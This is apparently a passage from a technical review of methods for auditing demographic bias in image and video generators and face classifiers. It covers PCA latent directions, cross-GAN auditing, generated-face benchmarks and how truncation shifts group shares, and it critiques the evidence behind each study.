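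Zeng and colleagues also conclude that SDXL is more biased than Stable Diffusion 1.5 because its gaps are larger. Distances in two different h-spaces may not be on the same scale, so the better evidence is that SDXL generated a smaller share of women for eight of the ten professions. That evidence still seems to come from small samples, since the percentages are consistent with about 60 images per profession for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 30 for SDXL.

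The measured gaps also depend on how the prompts specify gender. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, gaps measured with "woman" and "man" had a correlation of 0.92 with those measured with "female" and "male". The correlation was 0.86 for phrases such as "a doctor who is a woman", 0.85 for first names, 0.84 for pronouns and 0.72 for honorifics such as "Ms." and "Mr." In SDXL, it was at least 0.96 for both "woman" and "man" and the pronouns, but only 0.66 for "who is a woman", 0.62 for first names and 0.50 for honorifics. The team suggests that names also hint at age and culture. A few of the neutral prompts are flawed because they contain a gendered pronoun, such as one in which a lawyer reviews documents "at his desk" and another in which a teacher organises a trip with "her students".

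SCALEX can also rank many descriptions at once. Zeng and colleagues compared gender-neutral descriptions of hair with "a photo portrait of a man" and "a photo portrait of a woman". A bald head with a well-groomed beard was closest to the man, and shoulder-length hair with soft curls was closest to the woman. In a similar ranking by race, a curly afro was closest to "African", and long, wavy hair fading to blonde was among the furthest. These results are unsurprising, and they do not measure how often the generator gives each hairstyle to each group.

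Automatic naming still requires someone to supply the words. SCALEX could reveal a link like the one GANSpace found between masculine faces and microphones only if a prompt mentioned microphones. Clustering reduces this limitation slightly. When the team grouped the vectors of 24,700 captions of food, they did not expect square plates and rectangular plates to form separate clusters, but they did. However, the method named those clusters from the captions, so it could not name an association that no caption mentions.

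### Transformer-based generators

PCA in h-space, the Jacobian from x to h, and SCALEX all rely on the U-Net's middle layer, which transformer-based generators usually lack. Zeng and colleagues leave the extension to transformers for future work, and Park and colleagues leave open whether a transformer has a layer with similar properties.

SliderSpace and ELROND avoid the problem because neither needs the middle layer. Gandikota and colleagues found sliders for "toy", "monster" and "dog" in FLUX Schnell, a transformer-based generator, but show none for people. Skierś and colleagues applied ELROND to the same model and included "person". They report directions for "demographic and environmental attributes", and one that shows the person from behind. The evidence is example pictures, without scores for gender, age or skin colour. Sparse autoencoders are another option, and Skierś and colleagues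 cite a 2025 method, TIDE, that trains them on the activations of diffusion transformers.

All these methods require access to the generator's weights or internal vectors, which companies that sell image generation online rarely provide. The first two steps of SliderSpace would still work, because they need only finished pictures. An auditor could generate several thousand portraits from one prompt, run PCA on their CLIP vectors, and look at the pictures at both ends of each component. This would show how the outputs differ, but without the sliders the auditor could not change one face along a component while keeping the rest of the picture fixed.

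## Principal components in video models

If a video model stores appearance in a static code, separate from motion, that code is an obvious place to look for apparent age, gender and skin colour using PCA. DiffSDA, the video autoencoder whose altered clips misled an expression classifier, is built this way, and Zisling and colleagues ran PCA on its static codes.

Earlier GANs also separated appearance from motion. MoCoGAN (2018) used separate random codes for the two. Its successor, MoCoGAN-HD (2021), keeps a pretrained image GAN fixed and trains a second network to trace a path through the GAN's latent space, with each step expressed in principal components. It uses these components to animate a face, whereas DiffSDA's static components change the face's appearance.

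### Static and motion codes

DiffSDA processes a short clip in four steps:

1. An existing image autoencoder compresses each frame from 256 by 256 pixels to a grid of 4,096 numbers.
2. A U-Net extracts features from each frame, and a recurrent network reads them in order.
3. The final state of the recurrent network becomes the static code s. A second recurrent network produces a motion code d for each frame.
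4. A diffusion decoder rebuilds each frame from noise, guided by s and that frame's motion code.

For VoxCeleb, a clip has ten frames, s has 512 numbers and each motion code has only 12.

Zisling and colleagues rely on two constraints to produce the separation, since nothing in the training loss explicitly rewards it. Every frame receives the same s, so s cannot record where the head is in one particular frame. The motion codes are too small to hold much information about appearance.

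"Static" here means anything that stays constant throughout a clip, including the lighting, background, clothes and camera quality as well as the person's face.

### Traversals on face video

To find directions, the team sampled 2¹⁵ (32,768) static codes and ran PCA on them. They then took the static code of a real test video and shifted it along a component vᵢ:

s̄ = ((s − μ)/σ + α√h vᵢ)σ + μ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the sampled codes, h is the length of the static code and α sets the size of the step. The formula standardises the code, adds the component and undoes the standardisation. When α is 0, s̄ equals s. The decoder then combines s̄ with the video's original motion codes.

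The factor √h makes α a poor measure of how unusual an edit is. If the components come from standardised codes, α = 1 is a step of 3.2 standard deviations along a component with 10% of the variance, but 10 standard deviations along one with 1%. A later component may therefore seem powerful only because the step along it is more extreme. An auditor who repeats the method should standardise the codes before running PCA, since otherwise the shift does not exactly follow the component.

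On VoxCeleb, moving along one component made faces look more masculine in one direction and more feminine in the other. Other traversals made faces look older, darkened or brightened the hair, changed skin colour, or blurred the video. PCA on the motion codes produced components for head rotation, facial expression, and opening and closing of the eyes and mouth.

Keeping motion separate from static features is useful for an audit. The second GANSpace component in StyleGAN2 changed apparent gender but also turned the head. DiffSDA holds the motion codes fixed during a static traversal, so a gender component should not turn the head.

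The evidence is limited to selected pictures, with two examples in the appendix for each of the six changes. Zisling and colleagues do not score the attributes, say how many components they examined or report how often an edit worked. They present the traversals as a step toward disentanglement, not as a bias audit. The pictures are reasonable evidence that the model encodes these attributes, but they are not evidence of skew.

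The blur component also suggests a possible error in measuring age, because blur hides wrinkles and an age classifier could easily score a blurrier face as younger. VoxCeleb's clips come from YouTube, where picture quality varies between videos but is fairly constant within each one, which would explain why the static code records it. The skin-colour component needs to be checked for a similar error from studio lighting, which is also often constant within a clip.

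A static traversal also cannot reveal associations between appearance and motion. If women in the training clips smile more than men, moving toward "female" will not add a smile, because the smile belongs to the motion codes. There is some evidence that the two kinds of code are related. When the team trained one model to generate both together, its clips had a Fréchet video distance (the video counterpart of FID) of 65.2 from real ones, compared with 75.0 when separate models generated them.

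### Identity after a motion swap

Zisling and colleagues write that other static features and the motion are "fully preserved" in the gender traversal. Another experiment in the paper suggests that the separation is much less complete.

They trained four smaller versions of the model on VoxCeleb, varying the size of the motion codes and whether all frames shared one static code. They then kept one clip's static code, replaced its motion codes with another clip's, and used a face-recognition network to check whether the identity stayed the same. They also ran the reverse test, keeping the motion codes and replacing the static code, and measured how far the facial landmarks moved from their original positions.

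| Numbers in each motion code | Static code shared? | Identity verified | Landmark error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | yes | 64% | 2.9 |
| 128 | yes | 18% | 2.1 |
| 16 | no | 57% | 12.6 |
| 128 | no | 48% | 12.3 |

With a shared static code, enlarging the motion codes from 16 to 128 numbers cut the verification rate from 64% to 18%. The larger codes preserved motion slightly better but evidently also carried much of the person's appearance.

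A traversal would not detect this leak because it keeps the video's own motion codes. Any appearance stored in them belongs to the right person and helps to hold the face steady. A swap brings in another person's motion codes, along with any of that person's appearance they contain. If the motion codes held all of the appearance, a static traversal would change nothing, so every feature would be preserved. Preservation during a traversal is therefore weak evidence that the codes are separate.

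The decoder's starting noise may add to the difference. For swaps, the team computes this noise from the clip that supplies the motion, which improves the results. The noise can also carry some of that clip's appearance. If a traversal starts from noise computed from the original video, the same effect would help preserve the original face.

The 64% does not measure how often the traversals failed, and it does not apply directly to the model that produced them. That model has a static code of 512 numbers instead of 128, and motion codes of 12 instead of 16. It also preserved identity somewhat better in swaps, with an average identity distance of 0.85, against 0.93 for the best comparable small model. But the distance was only 0.37 when it reconstructed a video without a swap, so swapping the motion still changed the measured identity considerably. Part of that change may come from the new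 pose and expression, which also affect face-recognition networks.

The leak was much smaller on MUG, the dataset of acted emotions. Swaps preserved identity 96% of the time with 64-number motion codes and 92% of the time with 256-number codes.

A better test of a "gender" or "age" component would combine the two experiments. The auditor would shift the static code, decode it with motion codes from several other people, and score every frame. If the change in apparent age persists across these motion codes, the static code probably controls it. Scoring every frame would also show whether the attribute changes from frame to frame.

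### The autoencoders of text-to-video systems

PCA gives quite different results on the autoencoders in large text-to-video systems. Most of these autoencoders have no static code. *Delving into Latent Spectral Biasing of Video VAEs for Superior Diffusability* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies autoencoders that turn a clip into a grid of vectors. In its main design, a clip of 17 frames at 512 by 512 pixels becomes about 5,000 vectors of 48 numbers, and each vector covers a small patch of the picture over a few frames.

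The researchers pooled the vectors from all positions and clips before computing the components. To see what the components carry, they kept only some of them and decoded the resulting vectors. Components 1 to 4 carried blurred contours, coarse motion and colour, while those from the tenth onward carried edges and further motion information. The researchers did not examine demographic attributes.

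A component of this kind is unlikely to change apparent gender cleanly. Widening a jaw requires different changes at different positions, but a component is a single list of 48 numbers that describes how the channels vary at any position. Adding a colour component everywhere would tint the whole clip, including the skin, so an auditor could mistake the component for a skin-colour direction.

The ranking of these components also depends partly on engineering choices. Liu and colleagues concentrate the variance in fewer components because this helps the diffusion model train faster. One of their techniques hides random parts of the grid during training, which forces the encoder to put the essential information into fewer components. With the full method, reconstruction quality fell only slightly, from 38.1 to 37.8 decibels on a standard measure of pixel accuracy. Two autoencoders can therefore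 reproduce the same faces about equally well but have very different shares of variance in their leading components.

### A gender axis in the text encoder

In a text-to-video model, an auditor can also look for directions in the vectors that represent the prompt. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRT2V*, did this with CLIP's text encoder and 16 occupations. Their axis is supervised:

1. For each occupation, write neutral, male and female versions of the same prompts, such as "a doctor", "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", each followed by an activity.
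2. Encode them as vectors n, m and f.
3. Compute the lean, n·m − n·f, which is positive if the neutral prompt is closer to the male one.
4. Take the difference m − f, scaled to length 1, as the occupation's gender direction.
5. Average these directions, giving more weight to occupations with a stronger lean, and scale the result to length 1. This is the gender axis g.
6. Score each occupation by n·g.

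Zhong and colleagues match the sign of each occupation's direction to the occupation's gender lean. Taken literally, this makes directions for female-leaning jobs point the opposite way from those for male-leaning jobs, so they partly cancel when added, which could weaken the axis. Keeping every direction pointing from female to male would avoid the problem.

The team then generated 100 videos from a neutral prompt for each of four occupations. The CEOs and doctors were mostly men, and the nurses and teachers were mostly women, as the scores predicted. Four matches are weak evidence, because random guesses would get all four right one time in 16 and the team chose jobs with well-known gender imbalances.

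In a second experiment, Zhong and colleagues changed the text vectors before generation. They used Open-Sora, an openly available text-to-video model, to generate 60 videos per occupation. They compared their own method with FairImagen, which they adapted from image generation. FairImagen uses a PCA-based projection to remove gender information from the text vectors, while their method moves each prompt's vector along the arc between its male and female versions.

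They report how far the gender split is from even on a scale from 0 to 0.216. Converting the human-checked values back into percentages gives the share of the more common gender:

| Occupation | Open-Sora | With FairImagen | With FairT2V |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Doctor | 96% | 91% | 68% |
| Nurse | 99% | 97% | 71% |
| Teacher | 63% | 62% | 62% |

The PCA-based projection made little difference to the gender imbalance, while FairT2V reduced it substantially for three of the four jobs. The measure does not record which gender is more common, so it would not show whether a method had reversed the imbalance.

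Zhong and colleagues conclude that the text encoder is the primary source of the bias. Their experiment shows that changing the text vector changes who appears. Adding "female" to a prompt also does this, regardless of where the default came from, so this result doesn't establish the source of the bias. The video model may have learned from its own training clips to generate a man for "CEO". Retraining it on balanced clips with the same text encoder would help separate the two explanations.

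### Who appears in generated videos

Other studies examine finished videos instead of internal vectors. In *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models*, Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's original Sora 12 short prompts, such as "A CEO working" and "A confident person", and generated ten videos for each. Every nurse and secretary was a woman, every muscular person was a man, and CEOs were overwhelmingly men. The videos for "ugly" were balanced between men and women. The paper is inconsistent about "doctor", describing the results as somewhat balanced in one place and predominantly male in another.

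Ten videos per prompt leave a lot of uncertainty. A generator that showed women in 74% of its nurse videos would still show women in all ten about once in 20 attempts. But the team also tried the prompt "A CEO working. It could be male or female" and again got men in all ten videos, which makes chance a less plausible explanation for the CEO result.

Sora did produce male nurses when prompted for them, so it encoded the combination but rarely, if ever, showed it by default. Nadeem and colleagues also noticed associations they had not set out to test: frail people were mostly old, confident people wore formal clothes, and secretaries were often talking on wired telephones. Looking at ordinary outputs can reveal unexpected associations, much as GANSpace's traversals revealed microphones.

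According to Futurism, a *WIRED* investigation found that Sora sometimes ignored instructions to depict certain groups. The people in its videos also overwhelmingly looked young, slim and attractive.

Further training can shift these defaults. Cai, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a video model with reward models trained on human preferences in *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025). They wrote prompts for 42 activities, such as baking and driving, and used three vision-language models to classify the apparent gender and ethnicity of the main person in 16 frames of each video.

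Reward models that favoured men or women shifted the videos towards the favoured gender. The tuning also made apparent gender and ethnicity more consistent across frames. This is mostly an improvement, since a person's apparent ethnicity should not change during a clip, but it also makes stereotyped portrayals last for the whole video. Cai and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the people who supplied the preferences, because the two preference datasets they examined strongly favoured images of White people.

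## Using traversals to compare generators and to test face classifiers

An auditor may want to know how a new generator differs from an established one, for example whether it no longer produces faces with glasses. Image-quality scores such as FID don't show this. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) found that the checkpoint with the best image scores does not always have the smallest shift in attributes between the training data and the generated images.

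Olson and colleagues instead compare two GANs attribute by attribute. Their method, cross-GAN auditing (xGA), takes an established "reference" GAN and a new "client" GAN and looks for directions that correspond to three kinds of attributes. Common attributes exist in both models, missing attributes only in the reference, and novel attributes only in the client.

### Cross-GAN auditing

Two GANs that were trained separately have unrelated latent spaces, so comparing their direction vectors would be meaningless. But their images can be compared. xGA passes the images from both GANs through an outside image-recognition network, F, and learns the directions from what happens there:

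1. Generate images from random codes in each GAN, before and after a step along each candidate direction.
2. Convert the images into feature vectors with F, and compute the effect of each step, h = F(edited image) − F(original image).
3. Adjust the directions as in LatentCLR, so that each has a consistent and distinctive effect.
4. For common attributes, pair each direction in the client with one in the reference and also reward the pair for having similar effects.
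5. For missing attributes, push directions in the reference toward images that look out of distribution to the client. For novel attributes, do the reverse.

The fifth step needs a measure of how foreign an image is to the client. Olson and colleagues train a small network to estimate the density ratio

γ(x) = p_client(x) / p_reference(x)

which is how common features like those of image x are among the client's outputs, relative to the reference's. If 5% of the reference's faces wear hats but only 0.05% of the client's do, the ratio for a typical face with a hat is about 0.01. A reference direction that lowers the ratio therefore adds something the client seldom produces. "Missing" can mean rare as well as absent.

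For F, the team used a network trained to ignore visual style, so that it can match a smile in a cartoon with a smile in a photograph. They set the method to find 12 common, four missing and four novel attributes, which took about four hours on one graphics card. When they compared a CelebA GAN with one trained on museum portraits, a common direction made faces look like sketches, even though the CelebA GAN was trained only on photographs. Large cartoon eyes were a novel attribute of a GAN trained on Disney-style faces.

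### Seven GANs with known gaps

To test the method, Olson and colleagues trained seven client GANs on subsets of CelebA that each left out certain faces, and compared them with a GAN trained on the full dataset. A classifier trained on CelebA's labels then scored the edits.

The alignment score measures how similarly paired directions change facial attributes in the two GANs. For each pair, the team lists the average absolute change in every attribute score, once for the client GAN and once for the reference GAN. The alignment score is the cosine between the two lists, averaged over the 12 pairs. xGA scored 0.66, and the best of five older methods scored 0.57. The older methods found directions in each GAN separately and paired them using the same classifier that supplied the attribute scores, which makes xGA's lead more impressive.

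The score of 0.66 is based on cosine similarity and isn't the fraction of pairs that matched. The changes are absolute values, so even unrelated directions have a cosine above zero, and a direction that adds beards matches one that removes them. The score also varied widely across the seven GANs, with a standard deviation of 0.15. It was 0.83 for the GAN without glasses, but only 0.36 for one of the two single-gender GANs, where all five older methods did better.

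The recovery score measures whether the "missing" directions reveal what the team left out. For each direction, the team ranks the attributes by how much the direction changes them. The score is 1 divided by the best rank the omitted attribute gets in any direction. If hats were omitted and some direction changes them more than any other attribute, the score is 1, and if hats rank fourth at best, it is 0.25. When several attributes were omitted, the team averages their scores.

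The reported recovery score is 0.41 for xGA, with a standard deviation of 0.19, and 0.30 for LatentCLR, with a standard deviation of 0.33. xGA's figure matches the average over all 56 ordered pairs of the eight GANs. In seven of those pairs, the full CelebA GAN is the client, so nothing is missing and the score is automatically zero. With the full GAN as the reference, the averages are higher, at 0.56 and 0.50, and the individual results explain much of the spread:

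| Left out of the client's training data | xGA | LatentCLR |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Women | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glasses | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Hats | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Beards | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Beards and hats | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Smiles, glasses and ties | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Without the glasses test, LatentCLR would be slightly ahead. For beards, xGA's best direction changed 15 other attributes more than it changed the beard attribute. The score somewhat understates the direction's quality, because CelebA has several overlapping labels for facial hair and a good beard direction would change all of them, but this overlap can't explain a rank of 16.

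The results also depend on F, the outside network. With a version of CLIP as F, xGA ranked hats first but glasses only fifth. With three networks of a different design, vision transformers, the average alignment score fell to between 0.35 and 0.40. An auditor should therefore repeat the comparison with several outside networks, since one may detect an attribute that another misses.

Olson and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no guarantee that all prevalent factors are captured". One reason is the limit of four missing attributes, since a fifth might never get a direction. None of the seven tests removed people by skin colour, so it is unclear how well xGA would detect that a new generator had stopped generating dark-skinned faces.

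### Edited faces as test inputs

In a response table, a classifier measures how an edit changed a face. Edited faces can also test the classifier. If an edit adds makeup and leaves the mouth unchanged, a smile detector should give the same result before and after.

Denton and colleagues tested a smile detector trained on CelebA by moving generated faces along supervised directions for attributes such as youth and heavy makeup, then averaging the change in the smile score. They fitted each direction to groups with equal shares of smiling faces to keep smiling out of it. The score still rose or fell roughly in proportion to the size of the step, and the detector's label for some faces changed from "smiling" to "not smiling" although their mouths looked the same.

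The makeup direction also altered hair, so the detector may have been reacting to the makeup or to a side effect of the edit. Denton and colleagues proposed asking people what they see in the edited images, but they checked the mouths only by looking at examples themselves.

### Causes of error in gender classification

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, added the human ratings. They wanted to find out what causes gender classifiers to make mistakes, and built matched sets of faces that they call transects:

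1. Generate 5,000 random faces with StyleGAN2 and have crowd workers rate their skin colour, gender, age, hair length, facial hair, makeup and smile, and how fake they look.
2. Fit a direction to each attribute, and correct it so that moving along it leaves the predicted scores for the others unchanged.
3. Take a random code and move it to the point where skin colour, hair length and gender are all on the boundary between two categories.
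4. From there, generate all eight combinations of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance.
5. Have people rate the new images too, and treat their ratings as the truth even where they differ from what the edit intended.

The fifth step matters most. In one transect, the generator was supposed to produce a woman but raters saw a man, so the team counted the face as male. A classifier that labels it male is then correct.

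They made 1,000 transects, or 8,000 images. Annotating these and the first 5,000 faces took about 520,000 ratings at 1.2 cents each, or roughly $6,200. Removing faces that looked fake, ambiguous or not yet adult left 5,335 images. They used these to test two gender classifiers they had trained, one on CelebA and one on FairFace, a dataset designed to be balanced by race.

For comparison, they ran the classifiers on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which contains photographs of African and Scandinavian members of parliament. The two new classifiers made by far the most errors on dark-skinned women, as commercial classifiers had in an earlier study with this benchmark.

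The results from the transects differed. Errors were more common for women, especially women with short hair, but changing the skin colour made no consistent difference. The team then fitted a regression to predict errors from all the rated attributes together. Gender, facial hair, makeup, hair length and age had clear effects, while skin colour had a negligible one.

Balakrishnan and colleagues explain the disagreement by who is in the photographs. Very few of the light-skinned women in the benchmark have short hair, so hair length and skin colour vary together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier mislabels 20% of short-haired women and 2% of long-haired women, whatever their skin colour. If 60% of the dark-skinned women and 5% of the light-skinned women have short hair, the error rates are

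dark-skinned women: 0.60 × 20% + 0.40 × 2% = 12.8%

light-skinned women: 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.9%

The difference between these two rates would disappear in the transects, where light- and dark-skinned women have similar hair. An auditor who compared only the two rates would mistakenly attribute the difference to skin colour.

Both findings can be true. Dark-skinned women in the benchmark are misclassified more often, and the cause makes little difference to them, but it matters to an engineer who wants to fix the classifier. The benchmark suggests adding more dark-skinned women to the training data, whereas the transects suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour.

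There are reasons to doubt that skin colour has no effect, though. After collecting the ratings, the team noticed that turning dark-skinned men into women often added earrings. Nobody had rated earrings, so the regression could not correct for them. If the classifiers treat earrings as a sign of a woman, they would do unusually well on dark-skinned women, which could hide a real effect of skin colour. Lengthening a man's hair also sometimes gave him a beard, which probably explains why long-haired men were not misclassified more often.

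The edits also changed skin colour, which is only one of the ways the women in the parliamentary photographs differ. For example, the gap that remained after Muthukumar and colleagues cropped out the hair could come from makeup or facial structure, and a skin-colour direction would not test either.

The directions here were supervised, but an auditor could also build transects from principal components, as long as people rate the results. Seeing a component that added earrings might have helped the team notice the problem before they paid for the ratings.

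### Face recognition with generated identities

Testing face recognition is harder because it requires knowing whether two pictures show the same person, and generated faces don't depict real people. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) had people judge whether pairs of generated faces showed the same person. They used EG3D, a GAN that can turn a head without changing the rest of its latent code.

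They began with 1,000 random codes and kept 100 that gave realistic and varied faces. They moved each code along supervised directions to produce six faces, one for each combination of gender (male or female) and race (White, Black or East Asian). They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of each of the 600 faces, which gave 10,200 images. All six groups therefore have the same poses and lighting, which is very hard to arrange with photographs of real people.

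From these images, the team made 12,000 pairs that should show the same person and 36,000 that should show different people of the same race and gender. Nine people judged each pair. The team dropped the two highest and two lowest answers and averaged the other five to decide whether the pair counted as a match. In total, the team collected 555,000 judgements, including separate ratings of single images.

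They tested three publicly available research models. All three made the fewest errors on White men and women. When the age of the face varied, all three did worst on Black men. When the pose varied, one model did much worse on Black women than on any other group. Changes in lighting affected the groups more evenly, although another model was clearly worse on Black and East Asian women.

This does not contradict the result for skin colour in gender classification. The tasks differ, and a direction fitted to race labels can change the shape of a face as well as its colour.

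The main worry is that both the generator and the raters may handle some groups less well than others. If the generator learned from few Black faces, the Black identities it produces may look more alike, as the minority faces did in the autoassociative memory of O'Toole and colleagues. A recognition model would then confuse them more often, even if the model itself were unbiased. Human judgements correct for this only in part, because people tend to be worse at telling apart faces from groups other than their own. Liang and colleagues saw no differences between groups in the raters' answers, but they could not ensure that the raters came from different parts of the world. Asking the same raters to judge photographs of real people, whose identities are known, would be a good check, and the team suggests a comparison of this kind.

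### Latent Feature Alignment

In all these tests, somebody chose the attributes in advance. Serna (2025), in *Latent Feature Alignment*, looks for groups with high error rates without choosing any. The method starts from a face-recognition model, which converts each photograph into a vector of length 1, called an embedding. Two photographs count as the same person if the cosine between their embeddings is high enough. The search proceeds as follows:

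1. Start with a small group of photographs whose embeddings are similar.
2. Average their embeddings, giving each person equal weight however many photographs they have. The average is the group's direction, v.
3. Find the photograph outside the group whose embedding has the largest projection onto v, and add it.
4. Recompute v and repeat until the largest remaining projection falls below a threshold.
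5. Measure how often the model mistakes different people in the group for the same person.

Serna applied this method to Racial Faces in the Wild, a set of about 40,000 photographs of people from four racial groups, and examined four of the groups that the method found. For comparison, he built matching groups from attribute labels that five vision-language models agreed on. The table gives the false match rate, which is the share of pairs of different people that ArcFace, a widely used recognition model, accepts as the same person.

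| Group | Found by the method | Built from labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random faces | 0.6% | |
| Blonde white women | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| Young Indian women | 18.0% | 5.2% |
| Indian men in turbans | 21.5% | 15.2% |
| Chinese men with moustaches, in black-and-white photographs | 31.8% | 14.5% |

The first column of results exaggerates the problem because the method selects faces whose embeddings are close together, which itself raises the false match rate. If two embeddings have projections p₁ and p₂ onto v and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine is p₁p₂. When both projections are 0.45, the cosine is about 0.2, the cut-off for a match in this test.

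The groups built from labels don't have this problem. They also show that the random sample is too easy a baseline, because it mixes men with women and people of different races, who are easy to tell apart. The most informative comparison is between similar groups, where the rate for Indian men in turbans is still more than nine times that for blonde white women. Some of the gap may come from the turbans, which hide hair that would help to distinguish people.

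To see what a group has in common, Serna uses arc2face, a generator that draws a face from an ArcFace embedding. Serna moves an embedding toward the group's direction and decodes it, and the shared attributes appear on a new face. For example, the third group's direction added a turban. The directions came from one dataset but also worked on faces from CelebA, so they aren't just quirks of the original photographs.

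An attribute classifier's scores mostly matched the pictures. As faces moved toward the first group, the scores for blond hair, youth, female appearance and white skin rose, and the score for hats stayed flat. But the score for youth also rose when faces moved away from the group. Serna suggests that the space may be curved or the attributes entangled. Another possibility is that arc2face tends to generate young faces from unusual embeddings, in which case the traversal would show a tendency of the generator rather than of the recognition model.

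None of the vision-language models' labels recorded whether a photograph was black and white, so a search based on labels would have missed this feature of the fourth group. But the group combines race, moustaches and a type of photograph, and searching without labels can't show which of them causes the errors. As Serna notes, the method works only with existing photographs and cannot separate facial attributes from lighting, pose or resolution. The transect method could separate them by varying one at a time, so it could test the attributes that the search without labels suggests.

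### Counterfactuals from singular vectors

A counterfactual image shows what a face would look like if something about it were different. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, produce such images from directions that need no labels. Their method, DiDAE, uses CLIP to convert photographs into embeddings and stacks these as the rows of a matrix Z. Singular value decomposition then gives

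Z = UΣVᵀ

and the columns of V are the directions. These are the principal components only if the embeddings have been centred first, and Bender and Morik describe no such step.

To edit a photograph with embedding z, they reverse its coordinate c along one direction v:

z′ = z − 2cv

A diffusion model then turns z′ back into a picture. It starts from noise computed from the original photograph, which helps preserve the background and other details.

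A second version is aimed at a particular classifier. Bender and Morik approximate the classifier by a linear score w·z, whose sign gives the answer, and move along v just far enough to reverse the score:

z′ = z − 2 (w·z / w·v) v

If the resulting picture shows a different gender but the same hair colour, and the classifier's prediction of hair colour has changed, then the classifier was relying on gender. When the classifier hardly uses a direction, w·v is close to zero and the formula gives a very large step, so the picture may no longer look like a face. An auditor should therefore report the step size along with the picture.

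Bender and Morik tested this on classifiers for blond hair, trained on a version of CelebA in which gender predicted hair colour for 98% of the faces. They generated counterfactuals, kept those in which the hair had not really changed, and added them to the training data with their original labels. For a simple classifier built on CLIP, this raised the unweighted average accuracy across the four combinations of gender and hair colour from 55.0% to 72.3%. Deleting the unwanted directions from the embeddings raised it only to 66.8%. For a network trained from scratch, the gain was smaller, from 74.3% to 78.3%.

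It is unclear how much of this success is due to unsupervised directions, because DiDAE can also use directions fitted to labels and the face results are reported without specifying which kind was used. The team compared the two kinds on artificial pictures of a grey square on a grey background, where the singular vectors worked almost as well as the fitted directions for one classifier and slightly better for another. The first vector controlled the brightness of the square and the fourth that of the background, but the second and third mixed the square's horizontal and vertical positions. PCA has the same ambiguity when two attributes vary equally. Bender and Morik therefore say that the vectors may not correspond to any concept a person would recognise.

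DiDAE's speed is a clear advantage for audits. It produced about 12 face images per second, while the most successful competing method took around 50 seconds per image. But the competing method was more reliable, changing the output of the network trained from scratch by making a real change to the picture in 92% of cases, compared with 42% for DiDAE.

*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) objects to using generators for this purpose at all, because they can distort faces and mislead people and the classifiers trained on the results. It proposes making very small, targeted changes to the original photograph instead. This avoids adding unintended beards and earrings, and may well be better for retraining a classifier. But a change too small for a person to see can't show an auditor which attribute the classifier relied on.

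## What a direction shows about bias, and what only sampling shows

If moving along a direction darkens a generated face's skin, the generator can vary skin colour. That alone doesn't show how often dark-skinned people appear in its ordinary outputs. The images in a traversal, G(z + αd), depend on the generator, the starting code z and the direction d. A group's share of ordinary outputs also depends on how often each code is sampled, which an auditor can't measure by picking the codes.

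### Group shares and variance

PCA does use a sample of ordinary codes, so the variance along a skin-colour component might seem to reveal the groups' shares. An example with invented numbers shows why it doesn't. Suppose the typical faces of two groups, A and B, lie 2 units apart along one axis of a latent space, and the variance within each group is 0.25. If B's share is p, the total variance along the axis is

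0.25 + 4p(1 − p)

A separate lighting axis has a variance of 0.5.

| Share of group B | Variance along the group axis | Rank of the group axis | Distance of a typical B face from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 | first | 0.9 standard deviations |
| 10% | 0.61 | first | 2.3 standard deviations |
| 2% | 0.33 | second | 3.4 standard deviations |

A high rank can mean that the groups are balanced, as with the gender component of StyleGAN2. The variance can't show which group is the minority, because it is the same whether a group's share is 10% or 90%.

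The distances in the last column affect what a viewer sees. If the auditor displays faces from −2 to +2 standard deviations around the mean, the range extends well past the typical B face in the balanced model. In the 10% model, it stops 88% of the way from the typical A face to the typical B face, and in the 2% model only 59% of the way. A viewer might conclude that the 2% model can't generate group B faces, although one in 50 of the faces it ordinarily generates belongs to that group. Extending the range may not help, since GANSpace's leading components stop giving realistic faces beyond about two standard deviations.

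All three models could even share the same generator and differ only in the codes they sample. Moving a given face a given distance along the direction would then produce the same picture in all three.

### Truncation

StyleGAN users create much the same situation whenever they use truncation, which changes the codes but not the generator. It pulls every code toward the mean code μ:

w′ = μ + ψ(w − μ)

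With ψ = 1 the code stays as it is, and with ψ = 0 every picture shows the same average face. Values in between remove the most unusual codes, which improves the pictures but reduces their variety.

Truncation doesn't change the principal components, but it can remove a whole group from the outputs. It multiplies every centred code by ψ and therefore the covariance matrix by ψ², which leaves the eigenvectors, their ranks and their percentages of the variance unchanged. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) had crowd workers label the perceived race of 1,000 FFHQ photographs, and they labelled 69% as white, 4% as Black and 27% as neither. The faces from a StyleGAN2 model trained on FFHQ were also 4% Black without truncation, but 0% Black at ψ = 0.5.

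The invented example shows how this can happen. In the 10% model, the typical B face is 1.8 units from the mean, and the midpoint between the two groups is 0.8 units from it. Truncation at 0.5 moves the typical B face to 0.9 units from the mean, just past the midpoint, and the share of faces on B's side falls from 12% to 7%. Truncation at 0.25 leaves almost no faces on B's side. In the balanced model, the mean is the midpoint, so the split stays even.

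Truncation therefore favours whichever group is in the majority. Maluleke and colleagues confirmed this by running an automatic classifier on 10,000 faces at each of 11 truncation levels. In a model trained mostly on photographs of Black people, more truncation made the outputs more uniformly Black.

People use truncation because it makes pictures look better. Raters preferred faces truncated at 0.5 over untruncated ones in 58.7% of comparisons. An audit should therefore use the truncation level that users get, and report it.

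Text-to-image diffusion models have a comparable setting, the guidance scale w. At each step, the model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and combines the two:

ε = ε_without + w(ε_with − ε_without)

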